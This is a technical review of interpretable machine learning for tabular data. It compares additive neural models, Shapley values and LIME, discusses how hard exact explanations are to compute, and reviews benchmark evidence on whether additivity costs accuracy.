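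The coefficients still aren't slopes. For example, a single unit with B = 2, weights of 1 and 0, and inputs of 3 and 4 has an input vector of length 5 and a cosine of 0.6, so its output is 5 × 0.36 = 1.8. The unit's effective weights are 0.6 and 0, which attributes all of the 1.8 to the first input. But raising the second input from 4 to 5 reduces the output to 1.54, because it increases the angle between the input and weight vectors. Multiplying each slope by its input gives contributions of 2.95 and −1.15, which also add up to 1.8. The architecture determines which of these two attributions the user sees, but that doesn't make it the only reasonable one.

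*B-cos LM* (2025) adapts pretrained language models such as BERT in the same way, so that each piece of a text has its own contribution. It tests these contributions by removing the highest-ranked words and measuring how much the model's confidence falls. On this measure, its explanations of BERT's predictions scored 14.63 points higher on average than the best post-hoc explanations of conventional models. The model was also more confident when given only the highest-ranked words than when given the full text. These results are better evidence than an exact sum because they show what happens when the input changes.

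### Several curves for each input

Two designs from 2026 return to curves but let other inputs influence which curve applies. *Neural Additive Experts* (Xiong, Sinha and Zhang, 2026) gives each input several subnetworks, called experts, each of which produces a curve. A gate uses all the inputs to assign the curves weights that add up to 1. The input's contribution is the weighted average of the curves' heights at that input's value.

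This average always lies between the lowest and the highest curve, so a plot can show the full range of contributions that a value of the input could make, even in cases unlike the training data. In a model of California house prices, the range is wide for longitudes between −120 and −119, and most homes are near the bottom of it. The joint effect with latitude explains this pattern, since being on the coast raises the predicted price, while other places at the same longitude can lower it.

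Training can also penalize differences between an input's curves. At high settings, the curves merge and the model becomes a NAM. Xiong and colleagues measured additivity as the share of the variation in an input's contribution that depends on that input alone, averaged over the inputs. These are their results for the house prices:

| Penalty | Additivity | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.522 | 0.451 |
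| 0.1 | 0.562 | 0.451 |
| 1 | 0.639 | 0.458 |
| 10 | 0.897 | 0.515 |
| 100 | 1.000 | 0.582 |

At the recommended setting of 0.1, the model is much more accurate than a NAM (error 0.572) and nearly as accurate as XGBoost, a program for boosted trees (0.443). The best model with functions of pairs of inputs had an error of 0.476. But at the 0.1 setting, more than 40% of the variation in an average input's contribution comes from the other inputs.

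Xiong and colleagues consider one plot per input a complete explanation, whereas a model with pairs of inputs needs many surfaces. However, the plots are less complete than a NAM's, because a reader can't reproduce a prediction from them without knowing the gate's weights for that case. An input's curves also don't show the full effect of changing that input, because the change can alter the weights on the other inputs' curves.

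The division of the product x₁x₂ between the two inputs also remains ambiguous. To prove that their model can represent the product, Xiong and colleagues give x₁ one rising and one falling line and let x₂ set the weights used to average them. With slopes of 4 and −4, the lines equal 8 and −8 at x₁ = 2. When x₂ = 3, the weights are 0.875 and 0.125, and the average is 6. This construction assigns the whole product to x₁, but swapping the inputs' roles would assign it to x₂. The penalty favours sharing the product between them. If both inputs have the same distribution, giving each of them half the product halves the total penalty.

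### Curves that change between regions

*Interpretability-by-Design* replaces the gate with explicit, readable conditions. In its locally additive model, each input has up to four curves by default, and thresholds on other inputs determine which one applies. In the earlier bicycle example, the hour has one curve for working days and another for days off. At 8 a.m., the hour adds 246 rentals to the prediction on a working day and subtracts 122 on a day off. Going from 8 to 10 a.m. lowers the prediction by 353 on every working day and raises it by 134 on every day off.

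To find the conditions, the method trains an unrestricted model, by default XGBoost. For each input whose effect varies a lot between cases, it then grows a small decision tree that divides the data into regions where the effect is more uniform. It keeps only the trees that most help reproduce the unrestricted model's predictions, then fits the curves to the real outcomes. As in TabDistill, the unrestricted model only helps to choose the structure.

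Changing an input can still change the contributions of other inputs, which its own curve does not show. In the bicycle model, the curves for temperature and the year are replaced by different ones between 6 and 7 a.m., so moving from one hour to the other also changes the contributions of those two inputs. A dotted line marks this point on the plot for the hour, and an arrow shows that the additional change is always positive. It ranges from 36 to 334 rentals, depending on the other inputs. If a change in the hour crosses no dotted line, the curve gives its exact effect on the prediction.

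For an interaction like x₁x₂, the curve for x₁ could change with the value of x₂, or the curve for x₂ could change with the value of x₁. Since the tree for either input makes the other largely redundant, the method usually keeps just one and assigns most of the joint effect to that tree's input. If the two trees are almost equally good, a small change in the data could change which input gets most of the credit. When the researchers refitted the model on five overlapping parts of each data set, 71% of the inputs had the same tree structure every time. They leave whether the model's parts are identifiable to future work.

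Across 24 data sets, the locally additive model was never clearly less accurate than an EBM with one curve per input, and it was more accurate on 11. Where XGBoost beat the single curves, the locally additive model closed a median of 37% of the gap when predicting quantities and 31% when predicting classes. An EBM with functions of pairs of inputs was more accurate on 11 data sets, level on 12 and worse on one. It needed about 15 surfaces on average, while the locally additive model added about eight curves to the original ones.

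The curves also seem easier to use. In an online study, 25 people answered questions about how changing the hour would affect predicted rentals. They were right 54% of the time with the locally additive curves and 34% of the time with a curve and heatmaps from a model with pairs. The study didn't balance the order in which people saw the two kinds of plot, so practice or tiredness may explain part of the difference.

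## Leaving the network unrestricted and measuring effects afterwards

Users of post-hoc explanation train the most accurate model they can and quantify the inputs' effects afterwards. The best argument for this is that nobody knows in advance which restrictions are harmless. For example, someone who allows only single-input curves and pairwise interactions assumes that interactions among three inputs don't matter. Caicedo, De La Hoz and Alférez (2026) argue in *NObSP* that additive models give up flexibility to be interpretable, whereas a post-hoc method can describe a network that has already learned an arbitrary function.

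Many post-hoc methods need only a model's predictions, so they also work on boosted trees or on a model that another company built. Users can switch methods without retraining the model, and a bad explanation never makes the predictions worse. An xNN can serve as a post-hoc method by imitating another model, but LIME and Shapley values are much better known.

### LIME

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2016, approximates a model around a single case. It makes altered copies of the case, records the model's prediction for each, and gives more weight to the copies closest to the original. It then fits a linear formula with few inputs to these predictions and uses the formula's coefficients as the explanation.

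The answer depends on how close the copies are to the case. Suppose a model computes x³ and the case is x = 1. A straight line fitted to evenly spread copies within 0.1 of the case has a slope of about 3, the true slope at that point. With copies up to 2 away, the slope is 5.4. The first line is better for predicting the effect of a tiny change and the second for larger ones, so the user has to know how widely the method spread the copies.

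### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its members. Lundberg and Lee's SHAP (2017) made them a standard way to explain predictions. Shapley Explanation Networks apply them to small modules inside a network, but the formula works for any model with n inputs:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that doesn't include input i, and |S| is the number of inputs in the set. v(S) is the model's output when only the inputs in S are known, so the second bracket is what input i adds to the output once those inputs are known. The first bracket is the proportion of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. With three inputs, this proportion is 1/3 for the empty set, 1/6 for each of the two sets with one input, and 1/3 for the set with both. These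 weights sum to 1 for any number of inputs, so φᵢ is a weighted average of what input i adds.

Lundberg and Lee showed that Shapley values are the only additive scores, one per input, that meet three conditions. The scores must sum to the difference between the prediction and a baseline, a missing input must score zero, and an input's score must not fall if the model changes so that the input adds at least as much as before in every combination with other inputs.

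The formula does not define what it means for an input to be absent. A model needs a value for every input, so one must choose a substitute. This can be a fixed reference value. One can also take values from other rows of the data and average the resulting predictions, either regardless of the known inputs or only over cases that match them.

The two kinds of averaging agree when the inputs are independent, but they can differ greatly when they aren't. Suppose a model's output is x₁, and x₂ is a copy of x₁ in the data. Averaging over all rows gives x₁ all the credit, while averaging over matching cases gives each input half, because knowing x₂ reveals x₁ even though the model doesn't use x₂. But averaging over all rows can require predictions for impossible combinations of inputs, such as a three-year-old with a mortgage.

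The choice of baseline can change Shapley values even when inputs are independent. For f = x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ at x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 3, a baseline of zero for both inputs gives Shapley values of 5 and 6. Averaging over O'Neill and colleagues' artificial data, where x₁ averages 1 and x₂ averages −4, gives 0.5 and 17.5. The share of the total attributed to x₁ falls from 45% to less than 3%.

### Where the two approaches meet

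In an additive model with one function per input, learning the value of input i replaces the average of its shape function with the function's actual value. Nothing else in the sum changes, whatever is already known:

v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) = fᵢ(xᵢ) − average of fᵢ

The Shapley value is a weighted average of identical amounts, so it equals the shape function minus its mean. *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) derives this result for independent inputs, but its final formula mistakenly divides by n, although the weights already sum to 1. The result also holds for correlated inputs if the substitutes for absent inputs come from all rows of the data. The centred curves of a NAM therefore show its Shapley values.

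A pure interaction, by contrast, is a function of two inputs that averages zero whenever either input is held fixed. Learning the first input adds nothing, and learning the second adds the function's whole value. Each input comes second in half of the orders, so each is credited with half of that value.

This explains the scores of 0.5 and 17.5. In O'Neill and colleagues' data, the main effect of x₁ has a slope of −3, so at one unit above its average x₁ contributes −3. The main effect of x₂ is 14, and the remaining joint effect is 7. Each input receives half of the joint effect, so the scores are −3 + 3.5 = 0.5 for x₁ and 14 + 3.5 = 17.5 for x₂. The score for x₁ is small because its main effect and its half of the joint effect nearly cancel.

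The same rule extends to larger groups. One can write any model as a sum of main effects, pure effects of pairs, pure effects of triples, and so on. An input's Shapley value is its main effect, plus half of every pair effect it takes part in, a third of every triple effect, and so on. In 2022, Bordt and von Luxburg showed that each way of treating absent inputs determines one such sum. They also defined n-Shapley values, which report joint effects of up to n inputs separately. At n = 1 these are ordinary Shapley values, and when n equals the number of inputs they give the full sum. If no effect in the model involves more than n inputs, n-Shapley values recover the model's parts exactly, provided that the values substituted for absent inputs don't depend on the known inputs.

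A dense network can thus also be written as a sum, but the sum has far too many terms to read. Shapley values reduce it to one number per input, whereas NAMs and GAMI-Net leave most of the terms out of the model from the start.

### Objections and replies

The best-known objection to this approach is Cynthia Rudin's 2019 paper, which urged people to stop explaining black-box models in high-stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead. She argued that an explanation can't match the original model perfectly, because if it did, it could replace the model. By her argument, the explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases, and its users don't know which.

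This is a serious problem for LIME and for surrogate models. It applies less directly to exact Shapley values, which aren't meant to reproduce the model. They summarize it, and can be correct even though they are incomplete.

But people can easily read too much into such a summary. In the example above, x₁ contributes 0.5 relative to its average of 1. Moving x₁ from 2 back to 1 would lower the output by 4, not 0.5, because x₂ = 3. In a NAM, an input's contribution always equals the change in output from moving the input to its baseline, if the baseline is a particular value of the input. Otherwise, the two differ only by a constant that the curve shows.

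Defenders of Shapley values can point out that a NAM's contributions are also relative to a baseline. But changing a NAM's baseline shifts all of an input's contributions by the same amount, so comparisons between cases stay the same. When inputs interact, a new baseline can change comparisons between their Shapley values. If x₁ rises from 2 to 4 while x₂ stays at 3, the output of f rises by 8. The Shapley value of x₁ rises by 5 with zero baselines, but by only 1 when averaged over O'Neill and colleagues' data.

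Sudjianto and Zhang object that LIME and SHAP give only approximate explanations with many potential pitfalls, and that no single method can suit every model. They also think a bank would find a black-box model harder to defend to its regulators, although they were promoting their own interpretable designs. KernelSHAP is approximate because it fits a weighted linear regression to a sample of the possible sets of inputs instead of evaluating them all. One can estimate the sampling error by repeating the calculation, and reduce it by using more sets. More computation can't determine which baseline is appropriate, though, and even an exact calculation can assign a contribution to a suppressor variable, an input that helps only by cancelling noise in another.

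Tests by Caicedo and colleagues on nine tabular data sets provide some evidence on accuracy. They ranked each network's inputs by the average size of their contributions, and again by how much the predictions changed when each input was set to its baseline. The correlation between the two rankings was between 0.76 and 1 for KernelSHAP, with the lowest value for German loan applications. It was between 0.95 and 1 for Integrated Gradients, which adds up a network's slopes along a straight path from the baseline to the case. The test favours methods that measure the effect of changing one input at a time, so a correct Shapley value can score badly because it includes only half of a pair's joint effect.

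### How hard it is to compute exact values

Bassan and colleagues studied how the time needed for an exact explanation grows with the size of an additive model. Computer scientists usually consider a problem manageable if it can be solved in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube.

Many counting problems seem to be much harder. The class #P, pronounced "sharp P", contains problems of counting solutions, where any single solution is easy to check. A standard example is counting the combinations of true and false that satisfy a logical formula. A formula with 100 variables has about 10³⁰ possible combinations. A problem is #P-complete if it is in #P and is as hard as any other problem there. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for such a problem, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

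These are the results for exact Shapley values, with inputs treated as independent:

| Possible values of each input | Spline-based additive model, predicting a quantity | NAM or EBM, predicting a quantity | Any of these models, predicting a yes-or-no class |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed small set | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | #P-complete |
| A large range of whole numbers, or continuous | Polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

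A NAM can be very hard to explain because its Shapley value is the shape function minus its mean, and the mean can be hard to compute. Finding the shape function's value at a given input takes only one run of the subnetwork. If the input has a small set of possible values, one can find the mean by running the subnetwork on each value and averaging the results. A spline consists of simple polynomial pieces, so it can be averaged exactly with calculus. A subnetwork can have far too many pieces for either approach.

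The proof encodes many true-or-false variables in a single input. For example, any whole number from 0 to 7 has three binary digits, which can stand for variables A, B and C. ReLU units can extract these digits by repeated subtraction, and later layers can use them to check a logical formula. For the formula "(A or B) and not C", the subnetwork would output 1 for the numbers 2, 4 and 6 and 0 for the others, so its mean would be 3/8. Multiplying the mean by 8 gives the number of solutions. With 100 digits, the subnetwork would still be moderate in size, but its output could jump up and down an enormous number of times, and computing its exact mean would be as hard as counting the formula's solutions.

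This is a worst case, and training is unlikely to produce such a curve. For a curve that isn't extremely jagged, a grid of values gives a good estimate of the mean. If an input ranges from −1 to 1 and the slope of its curve never exceeds 10, averaging over the midpoints of 1,000 equal intervals gives an error of at most 0.005. If the baseline is the average over the training data, the grid is unnecessary, because running the subnetwork once for each row is enough. Agarwal and colleagues do this when they centre their curves. Bassan and colleagues recommend dividing inputs into bins, which many additive models already do.

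A neural additive model (NAM) can be evaluated on a grid of input values because each of its subnetworks has only one input. With 20 inputs and 100 values for each, this takes 2,000 subnetwork runs, whereas a dense network has 10⁴⁰ combinations of the same values. Additivity also matters because computing exact Shapley values for dense networks is #P-complete, even when every input has a small fixed set of values.

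Classification is harder to explain because Bassan and colleagues explain the final yes or no, which depends on whether the sum reaches a threshold. Each input's effect on that decision depends on all the others, so the shortcut for additive models no longer works. Explaining the log-odds before the threshold is applied is the same problem as explaining a predicted quantity.

Limiting the precision of the numbers also helps. Suppose 20 inputs have ten possible values each, and every contribution is a whole number of points between −10 and 10. There are 10²⁰ combinations but at most 401 possible totals. An algorithm can add one input at a time and count the combinations that produce each total.

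Additive models also simplify some other questions. A rejected applicant may want to know the smallest number of inputs that would have to change to reverse the decision. One can calculate how far each input could move the sum, then add these amounts, largest first, until the sum crosses the threshold. If an applicant is 1.5 points short and better values could add 1.2 points for income, 0.9 for debts and 0.4 for job history, changing income and debts is enough. This calculation takes polynomial time when inputs have few possible values. In a NAM with continuous inputs it can be intractable, because it requires finding the highest point of a subnetwork's curve, which may have an enormous number of peaks. But computer scientists generally believe that finding the highest point is easier than computing the curve's exact mean.

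Even when every curve in an additive model is visible, it can be hard to tell which inputs can change its decisions. Suppose three inputs contribute ±4, ±2 and ±0.5, and the model predicts yes when the sum is above zero. The first two always add up to at least 2 in size, so the third never changes a decision, even though its curve isn't flat. To check whether an input can change a decision, one has to find out whether the other contributions can bring the sum close enough to the threshold. Bassan and colleagues show that this is intractable in general, even for linear models with yes-or-no inputs.

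### Turning a dense network into an additive one

Some researchers train a dense network first and then extract an additive description from it. Lisboa, Ortega-Martorell and colleagues (2019), in *The Partial Response Network*, did this for yes-or-no outcomes. They shift the data so that every input has a median of zero and train a dense network, with a penalty that shrinks the weights of uninformative inputs. If g is the network's log-odds, the parts for single inputs and pairs are

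φᵢ(xᵢ) = g(0, …, xᵢ, …, 0) − g(0)

φᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) = g(0, …, xᵢ, …, xⱼ, …, 0) − φᵢ(xᵢ) − φⱼ(xⱼ) − g(0)

One method varies one or two of a dense network's inputs while holding the others at their medians, then subtracts the parts already accounted for. If this continued up to the group of all inputs, the parts would together reproduce the network exactly. The method keeps only single inputs and pairs, on the assumption that larger groups mostly represent noise.

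The Lasso, a regression method that sets unhelpful coefficients to zero, then selects the useful parts. Lisboa and colleagues copy the dense network's weights into a new network that contains only these parts, and continue training it. Their method reuses what the dense network learned about the effects of groups of inputs, whereas Enouen and Liu's SIANs use a dense network only to choose which groups to allow.

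They compared the AUCs on five data sets, averaged over ten random starts:

| Data set | Dense network | Partial Response Network | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.899 | 0.899 | 0.897 |
| German loan applications | 0.811 | 0.813 | 0.809 |
| Radar signals | 0.946 | 0.981 | 0.986 |
| Breast cancer, older data | 0.998 | 0.996 | 0.998 |
| Breast cancer, newer data | 0.993 | 0.993 | 0.989 |

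Lisboa and colleagues conclude that their network can overcome the trade-off between interpretability and performance, and suggest that removing noisy variables is the reason. None of the differences between their network and the alternatives was statistically significant, but the test sets were too small to rule out a modest loss. Training used at most 700 rows, which gives a dense network little chance to learn complicated interactions reliably.

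The results were also more stable. On the diabetes data, the standard deviation of the AUC across random starts fell from 0.036 for the dense network to 0.006. The method selected the same four inputs in all ten runs and a fifth in four of them. On the loan data, a model using three of the 24 inputs had an AUC of 0.789. Adding ten more inputs raised it to 0.813, which was within the smaller model's margin of error.

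The contributions are exact for the new network but only approximately explain the dense network it came from. Anyone who uses the new network for predictions is using an ordinary additive model with pairwise terms, so Rudin's objection doesn't apply.

NObSP, by Caicedo and colleagues, leaves the dense network in place. It relies on the last layer computing only a weighted sum of the activity in the layer before it. For each input, NObSP runs the data through the network with all other inputs set to their averages and records that earlier layer's activity. It then does the reverse, setting only that input to its average. Both sets of activity may contain patterns that could account for the same part of the predictions.

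To avoid counting the overlap between inputs twice, NObSP runs two regressions for each input. The first removes whatever the other inputs' activity can explain, both from the predictions and from the input's own activity. The second relates what is left of the predictions to what is left of that activity. Applying the second regression's coefficients to the input's original activity gives a curve that depends on that input alone. Subtracting the sum of these curves from the network's output leaves a remainder that should contain the interactions.

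The main test used 1,000 artificial cases generated from

y = |x₁| + x₂³ + exp(x₃) + sin(2x₄) + noise

with a fifth input that had no effect. NObSP's curves matched the true ones with an average R² of 0.989 (1 is a perfect match), compared with 0.966 for KernelSHAP and 0.922 for Integrated Gradients. NObSP also gave the irrelevant fifth input the smallest contributions.

This formula is additive, however, so it can't test how well NObSP separates main effects from real interactions. Caicedo and colleagues also didn't include a NAM, which would have been an obvious competitor. The exact Shapley values of the true formula would match the curves perfectly, so KernelSHAP's lower score must come from errors in the network or in the approximation. The network had probably learned some slight interactions that aren't in the formula. KernelSHAP divides these among the inputs, while NObSP leaves them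 in the remainder. Consistent with this, the sum of KernelSHAP's contributions reproduced the network's output with an R² of 1.000, compared with 0.975 for NObSP. NObSP may therefore have come closer to the true formula partly because it described the network less completely.

On nine real tabular data sets, NObSP scored higher than KernelSHAP on four, lower on four and the same on one. Integrated Gradients was best or tied for best on all nine. Caicedo and colleagues also compared pairs of real cases that differed mainly in one input, to see whether the contributions changed as much as the predictions did. In this comparison, NObSP did best on two data sets and KernelSHAP on most of the others.

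NObSP can also extract the effects of pairs of inputs, but each pair requires a further calculation. In preliminary experiments, Caicedo and colleagues found the size of the remainder hard to interpret. A user who sees a smooth curve for each input therefore can't easily tell how much of the network's behaviour the curves leave out.

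## Whether the restrictions cost accuracy

The main reason to train an unrestricted model and explain it afterwards (post-hoc explanation) is that it may predict more accurately than a network with restricted connections.

In 2019, Rudin and the historian Joanna Radin argued that one can generally find an interpretable model about as accurate as the best black box. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a later survey by Rudin and colleagues, repeats the claim and adds that most algorithms predict about equally well on tabular data. It also discusses the familiar choice between an accurate robotic surgeon that nobody understands and a less accurate human one, and argues that building an interpretable robot would remove the need to choose.

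The opposing view is that the restrictions must reduce accuracy when inputs interact. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) points out that most real relationships are not sums of one-input functions. Additive models therefore lose accuracy where interactions among many inputs dominate, although they remain competitive on small data sets. For example, a sum of one-input functions cannot fit f = x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ exactly, and its error has a fixed minimum above zero.

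Both views can be right, because the minimum error applies to one kind of model, whereas Rudin claims that some interpretable model will do well on each problem. Where a NAM fails, a model with functions of pairs of inputs or a short decision tree may succeed. The claim is hard to refute, because failing to find such a model doesn't show that none exists. The claim is also of limited use to people who want to quantify effects, since a model can be interpretable without quantifying each input's effect separately. They need to know how much accuracy additive models lose.

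### The designers' own tests

Agarwal and colleagues said that NAMs lose little accuracy on tabular data. They split the data into five parts and tested a model on each part after training it on the other four (five-fold cross-validation). Higher is better in the two AUC columns, and lower is better in the two columns of typical (root mean squared) error.

| Model | Deaths in intensive care (AUC) | Card fraud (AUC) | California house prices (error) | Credit scores (error) |
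|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear or logistic regression | 0.791 | 0.975 | 0.728 | 4.344 |
| NAM | 0.830 | 0.980 | 0.562 | 3.490 |
| EBM | 0.835 | 0.976 | 0.557 | 3.512 |
| Dense network | 0.832 | 0.978 | 0.492 | 3.324 |
| XGBoost | 0.844 | 0.981 | 0.532 | 3.345 |

The NAM and the dense network were practically tied on the two yes-or-no outcomes, but the dense network predicted house prices and credit scores more accurately. House prices in these data are in units of $100,000, so the typical error was about $56,000 for the NAM and $49,000 for the dense network. The NAM achieved 70% of the dense network's improvement over linear regression on house prices and 84% on credit scores.

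XGBoost beat the NAM on all four data sets, including the two where the NAM tied with the dense network. Comparing additive models only with dense networks can therefore understate the accuracy lost to the restriction.

O'Neill and colleagues tested whether adding functions of pairs of inputs would make the restricted model as accurate as a dense network. On the California prices, adding pairs reduced the mean squared error from 0.309 to 0.208, below the dense network's 0.235. On house prices in Boston, it reduced the error only from 0.098 to 0.084, compared with the dense network's 0.047. Across four other data sets, the model with pairs was clearly more accurate than the dense network on two, about as accurate on one and slightly less accurate on one.

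The comparison had no separate test set. Each score is the lowest validation error the model reached during training, averaged over several runs. Validation error fluctuates during training, so the lowest value is partly luck, and the error on new data would probably be higher. The model with pairs may have benefited more than the dense network because it trains in stages, and each stage gives it another chance to stop when the error happens to be low.

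O'Neill and colleagues also did not tune the dense network. They used the same fixed settings throughout, and acknowledge that they had spent more time experimenting with their own design. When predicting whether diabetes patients would return to hospital, the dense network did worse than logistic regression (a cross-entropy of 0.551 against 0.484, where lower is better). This suggests poor training rather than a limitation of dense networks. O'Neill and colleagues also left out boosted trees because they said Agarwal and colleagues had shown that NAMs beat XGBoost, but the table above shows the opposite.

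The Boston result is harder to dismiss, because even an untuned dense network had little more than half the error of the model with pairs. But the data set has only 506 rows, which leaves about 100 for validation.

### Comparisons across many data sets

Designers know their own models best and choose their own data sets, so broader comparisons are more informative. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off*, compared seven additive models with seven common machine-learning models on 20 tabular data sets. They tuned the models in 68,500 runs, about 245 for each combination of model and data set. They concluded that there is no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability for tabular data. Several of the same researchers had reached this conclusion in an earlier study, which compared five additive models with six conventional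 ones on twelve data sets, using default or recommended settings. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarizes that study.

A strict trade-off would mean that a more interpretable model is always less accurate, so a few data sets where an additive model is more accurate are enough to refute it. Black boxes could still be more accurate on average. The comparison also wasn't fully independent, because one of the researchers, Mathias Kraus, helped to develop IGANN, a neural additive model that performed well in it.

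In some fields, the restrictions seem to reduce accuracy only slightly. *Leveraging interpretable machine learning in intensive care* used hospital records to predict patients' deaths and lengths of stay. Its additive models had AUCs 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points lower than those of the black-box models.

*Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (Doohan, Kook and Burke, 2026) systematically reviewed 143 papers that had tested both kinds of model on the same real data, covering 430 data sets in total. The original researchers preferred the neural network on 27% of the data sets, preferred the additive model on 19%, and considered the two equal on 9%. They gave no clear verdict on the rest, often because they were more interested in a third model.

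The papers measured error on many different scales, so Doohan and colleagues divided the additive model's error by the neural network's and took the logarithm. The result is zero if the models are equally accurate and positive if the neural network is better. For the NAM on California house prices, for example, it would be log(0.562/0.492), or 0.13. They estimated how this number varied with the year, the field, the numbers of rows and inputs, and the size of the network, while allowing for similarities between results from the same paper.

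They found that neither neural networks nor additive models consistently performed better. Neural networks tended to do better on larger data sets and on those with more inputs, but this advantage shrank over time. Measured by AUC, neural networks had a slight advantage on data sets with at least 2,800 rows until about 2015, and additive models did better on those with up to 350 rows until about 2017. Neither difference has been statistically significant since.

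But the absence of a significant difference doesn't show that the models are equally accurate. The reference case in the analysis of typical errors is an engineering study from 2011 with few rows, few inputs and a small network. For this case, the estimated logarithm of the ratio of the additive model's error to the neural network's is 0.11, with a standard error of 0.28. The additive model's error could therefore be anything from about a third lower to almost twice as high.

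The neural networks in the review were also tiny. Where the papers gave enough detail, the median network had 21 parameters, not counting the input layer, whereas a single subnetwork in a standard NAM has about 6,400. Of the networks whose depth was known, 70% had only one hidden layer. The median data set had 1,400 rows and seven inputs, so a large network would have had little chance to show an advantage.

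After these adjustments, 76% to 97% of the remaining variation, depending on the measure, was between papers. How researchers prepare data and tune models, which few papers describe fully, may therefore matter more than the type of model.

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared interpretable methods only with one another, on 137 data sets with quantities to predict and 79 with yes-or-no outcomes. Its results therefore can't show how far these methods trail black boxes, but they do bear on Rudin's claim because they show how much the choice of interpretable model matters.

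EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a mathematical formula that fits the data, were consistently the best at predicting quantities, and a data set's characteristics helped to predict which model would do well. For yes-or-no outcomes, no method was consistently ahead, and these characteristics were not a useful guide. Someone looking for an accurate interpretable classifier may therefore have to try several kinds.

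### The best current models

TabArena is a public benchmark whose maintainers add new models as they appear. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025, *TabArena*) examined 1,053 data sets from earlier benchmarks and kept 51. They removed duplicates, artificial data, data that weren't originally tables, and tasks whose predictions nobody would really want. The benchmark tries each tunable model in its default configuration and 200 random ones, and allows up to an hour to train each configuration on each split of the data. It tests the models on separate data and repeats each test 9 or 30 times with different splits.

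TabArena ranks models by Elo rating, a system best known from chess. A model rated 400 points above another should beat it on about ten data sets for every one it loses. The scale assigns 1,000 points to a random forest with default settings, which is an average of many decision trees.

*TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the full rankings from October 2026. Besides the ratings, it lists each model's average gap to the best model on each data set, as a percentage of error. All the models below except Kumo-Tabular are tuned combinations of several configurations. In the last three rows, the gaps on the 38 classification data sets are calculated from the other two columns.

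| Model | Elo rating | Gap, all 51 data sets | Gap, 13 with quantities | Gap, 38 with classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular (pretrained) | 1,957 | 4.4% | 0.7% | 5.7% |
| RealMLP (improved dense network) | 1,476 | 15.1% | 7.4% | 17.7% |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 1,411 | 17.1% | 10.6% | 19.3% |
| Standard dense network | 1,271 | 19.2% | 13.1% | 21.3% |
| EBM | 1,254 | 20.6% | 16.4% | 22.1% |
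| Linear or logistic regression | 988 | 33.8% | 38.7% | 32.1% |

The rankings include no NAM or GAMI-Net, so the EBM stands in for the networks in this report's earlier comparisons. EBMs can include functions of pairs of inputs, so the table may understate how much accuracy is lost by allowing only single-input curves. Also, if several EBMs are combined by averaging their probabilities instead of their log-odds, the resulting model is no longer exactly additive on either scale.

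The EBM does nearly as well as a standard dense network, and the difference in their overall ratings is within the margin of error. The ratings imply that stronger unrestricted models would usually beat it, with LightGBM winning on about 71% of data sets, RealMLP on 78% and Kumo-Tabular on 98%. However, Elo ratings reflect how often a model wins but not by how much. The average gaps suggest that the EBM's error is only about 3% or 4% higher than LightGBM's.

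The leading models are pretrained transformers like TabPFN. Their order changes quickly and depends on which models a ranking includes. In September, *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) ranked a variant of its own model, TabPFN-3.5-Thinking, first. The October rankings don't include that variant, and two pretrained models, Kumo-Tabular and LimiX-2, are nearly tied for first.

Additivity alone can't explain most of the gap between the EBM and these leaders, since LightGBM has no such restriction and trails them by nearly as much. The more obvious explanation is that the leaders were pretrained on many other tables. But a pretrained additive model might not catch up. Pretraining may help because it teaches a model to recognize interactions from few examples, and an additive model couldn't use most of those interactions. GAMformer, which is both pretrained and additive, is only about as accurate on real data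 as other additive models.

Tuning also affects the comparison. With default settings, the EBM has a rating of 1,192, LightGBM 1,184 and XGBoost 1,209, so additivity does not appear to reduce accuracy. Tuning and combining configurations adds 227 points to LightGBM's rating but only 63 to the EBM's. Comparing models only at their default settings can therefore hide a difference that matters to someone willing to tune. The result also depends on which black box is used, because CatBoost, another program for boosted trees, has a rating of 1,361 with default settings.

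TabArena covers only data sets that have 500 to 250,000 training rows and can sensibly be split at random into training and test data. Only 13 of them involve predicting quantities, so the EBM's rating on those is very uncertain. The data sets are also public, so developers could adjust their pretraining until their models do well on them. BeyondArena, a newer benchmark with 142 data sets, includes tests on later periods and on groups absent from the training data. But the only additive models in its rankings, which Cheng and colleagues also reproduce, are linear, so the rankings can't show whether restricted models lose more or less accuracy than others when conditions change.

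### When the cost is large

The loss of accuracy depends first on how strongly the inputs interact. Allowing interactions between pairs of inputs halved the error on bicycle rentals in Chang and colleagues' tests, but on the intensive-care data, single-input curves alone come within about a percentage point of the best models. Designs that let inputs mix can recover much of the lost accuracy, as Neural Additive Experts did on the California prices and XNNTab did on classification data, but each input's contribution is then harder to interpret.

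The restrictions also seem to reduce accuracy more when models predict quantities than when they predict classes. On TabArena, the EBM trails the best model by 5.8 percentage points more than LightGBM does for quantities, and by 2.7 points more for classes. Agarwal and colleagues' results follow the same pattern, possibly because a yes-or-no outcome gives little information about the underlying probability. A patient with a 31% risk of death either dies or survives, so a model needs many similar patients to learn that an interaction raised the risk from 28%. Even if it learns this, its ranking of patients may hardly change.

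A restriction prevents a model from learning some real patterns, however much data there is, but it also reduces the number of false patterns the model can learn from noise. Its net effect on accuracy therefore depends on the number of rows in the training data. Suppose that, with n rows, an additive model's avoidable error is 2 + 1,000/n and a dense network's is 5,000/n. With 500 rows, the errors are 4 and 10, so the additive model is better. They are equal at 2,000 rows. With 20,000 rows, they are 2.05 and 0.25, and almost all of the additive model's error comes from interactions it can't represent.

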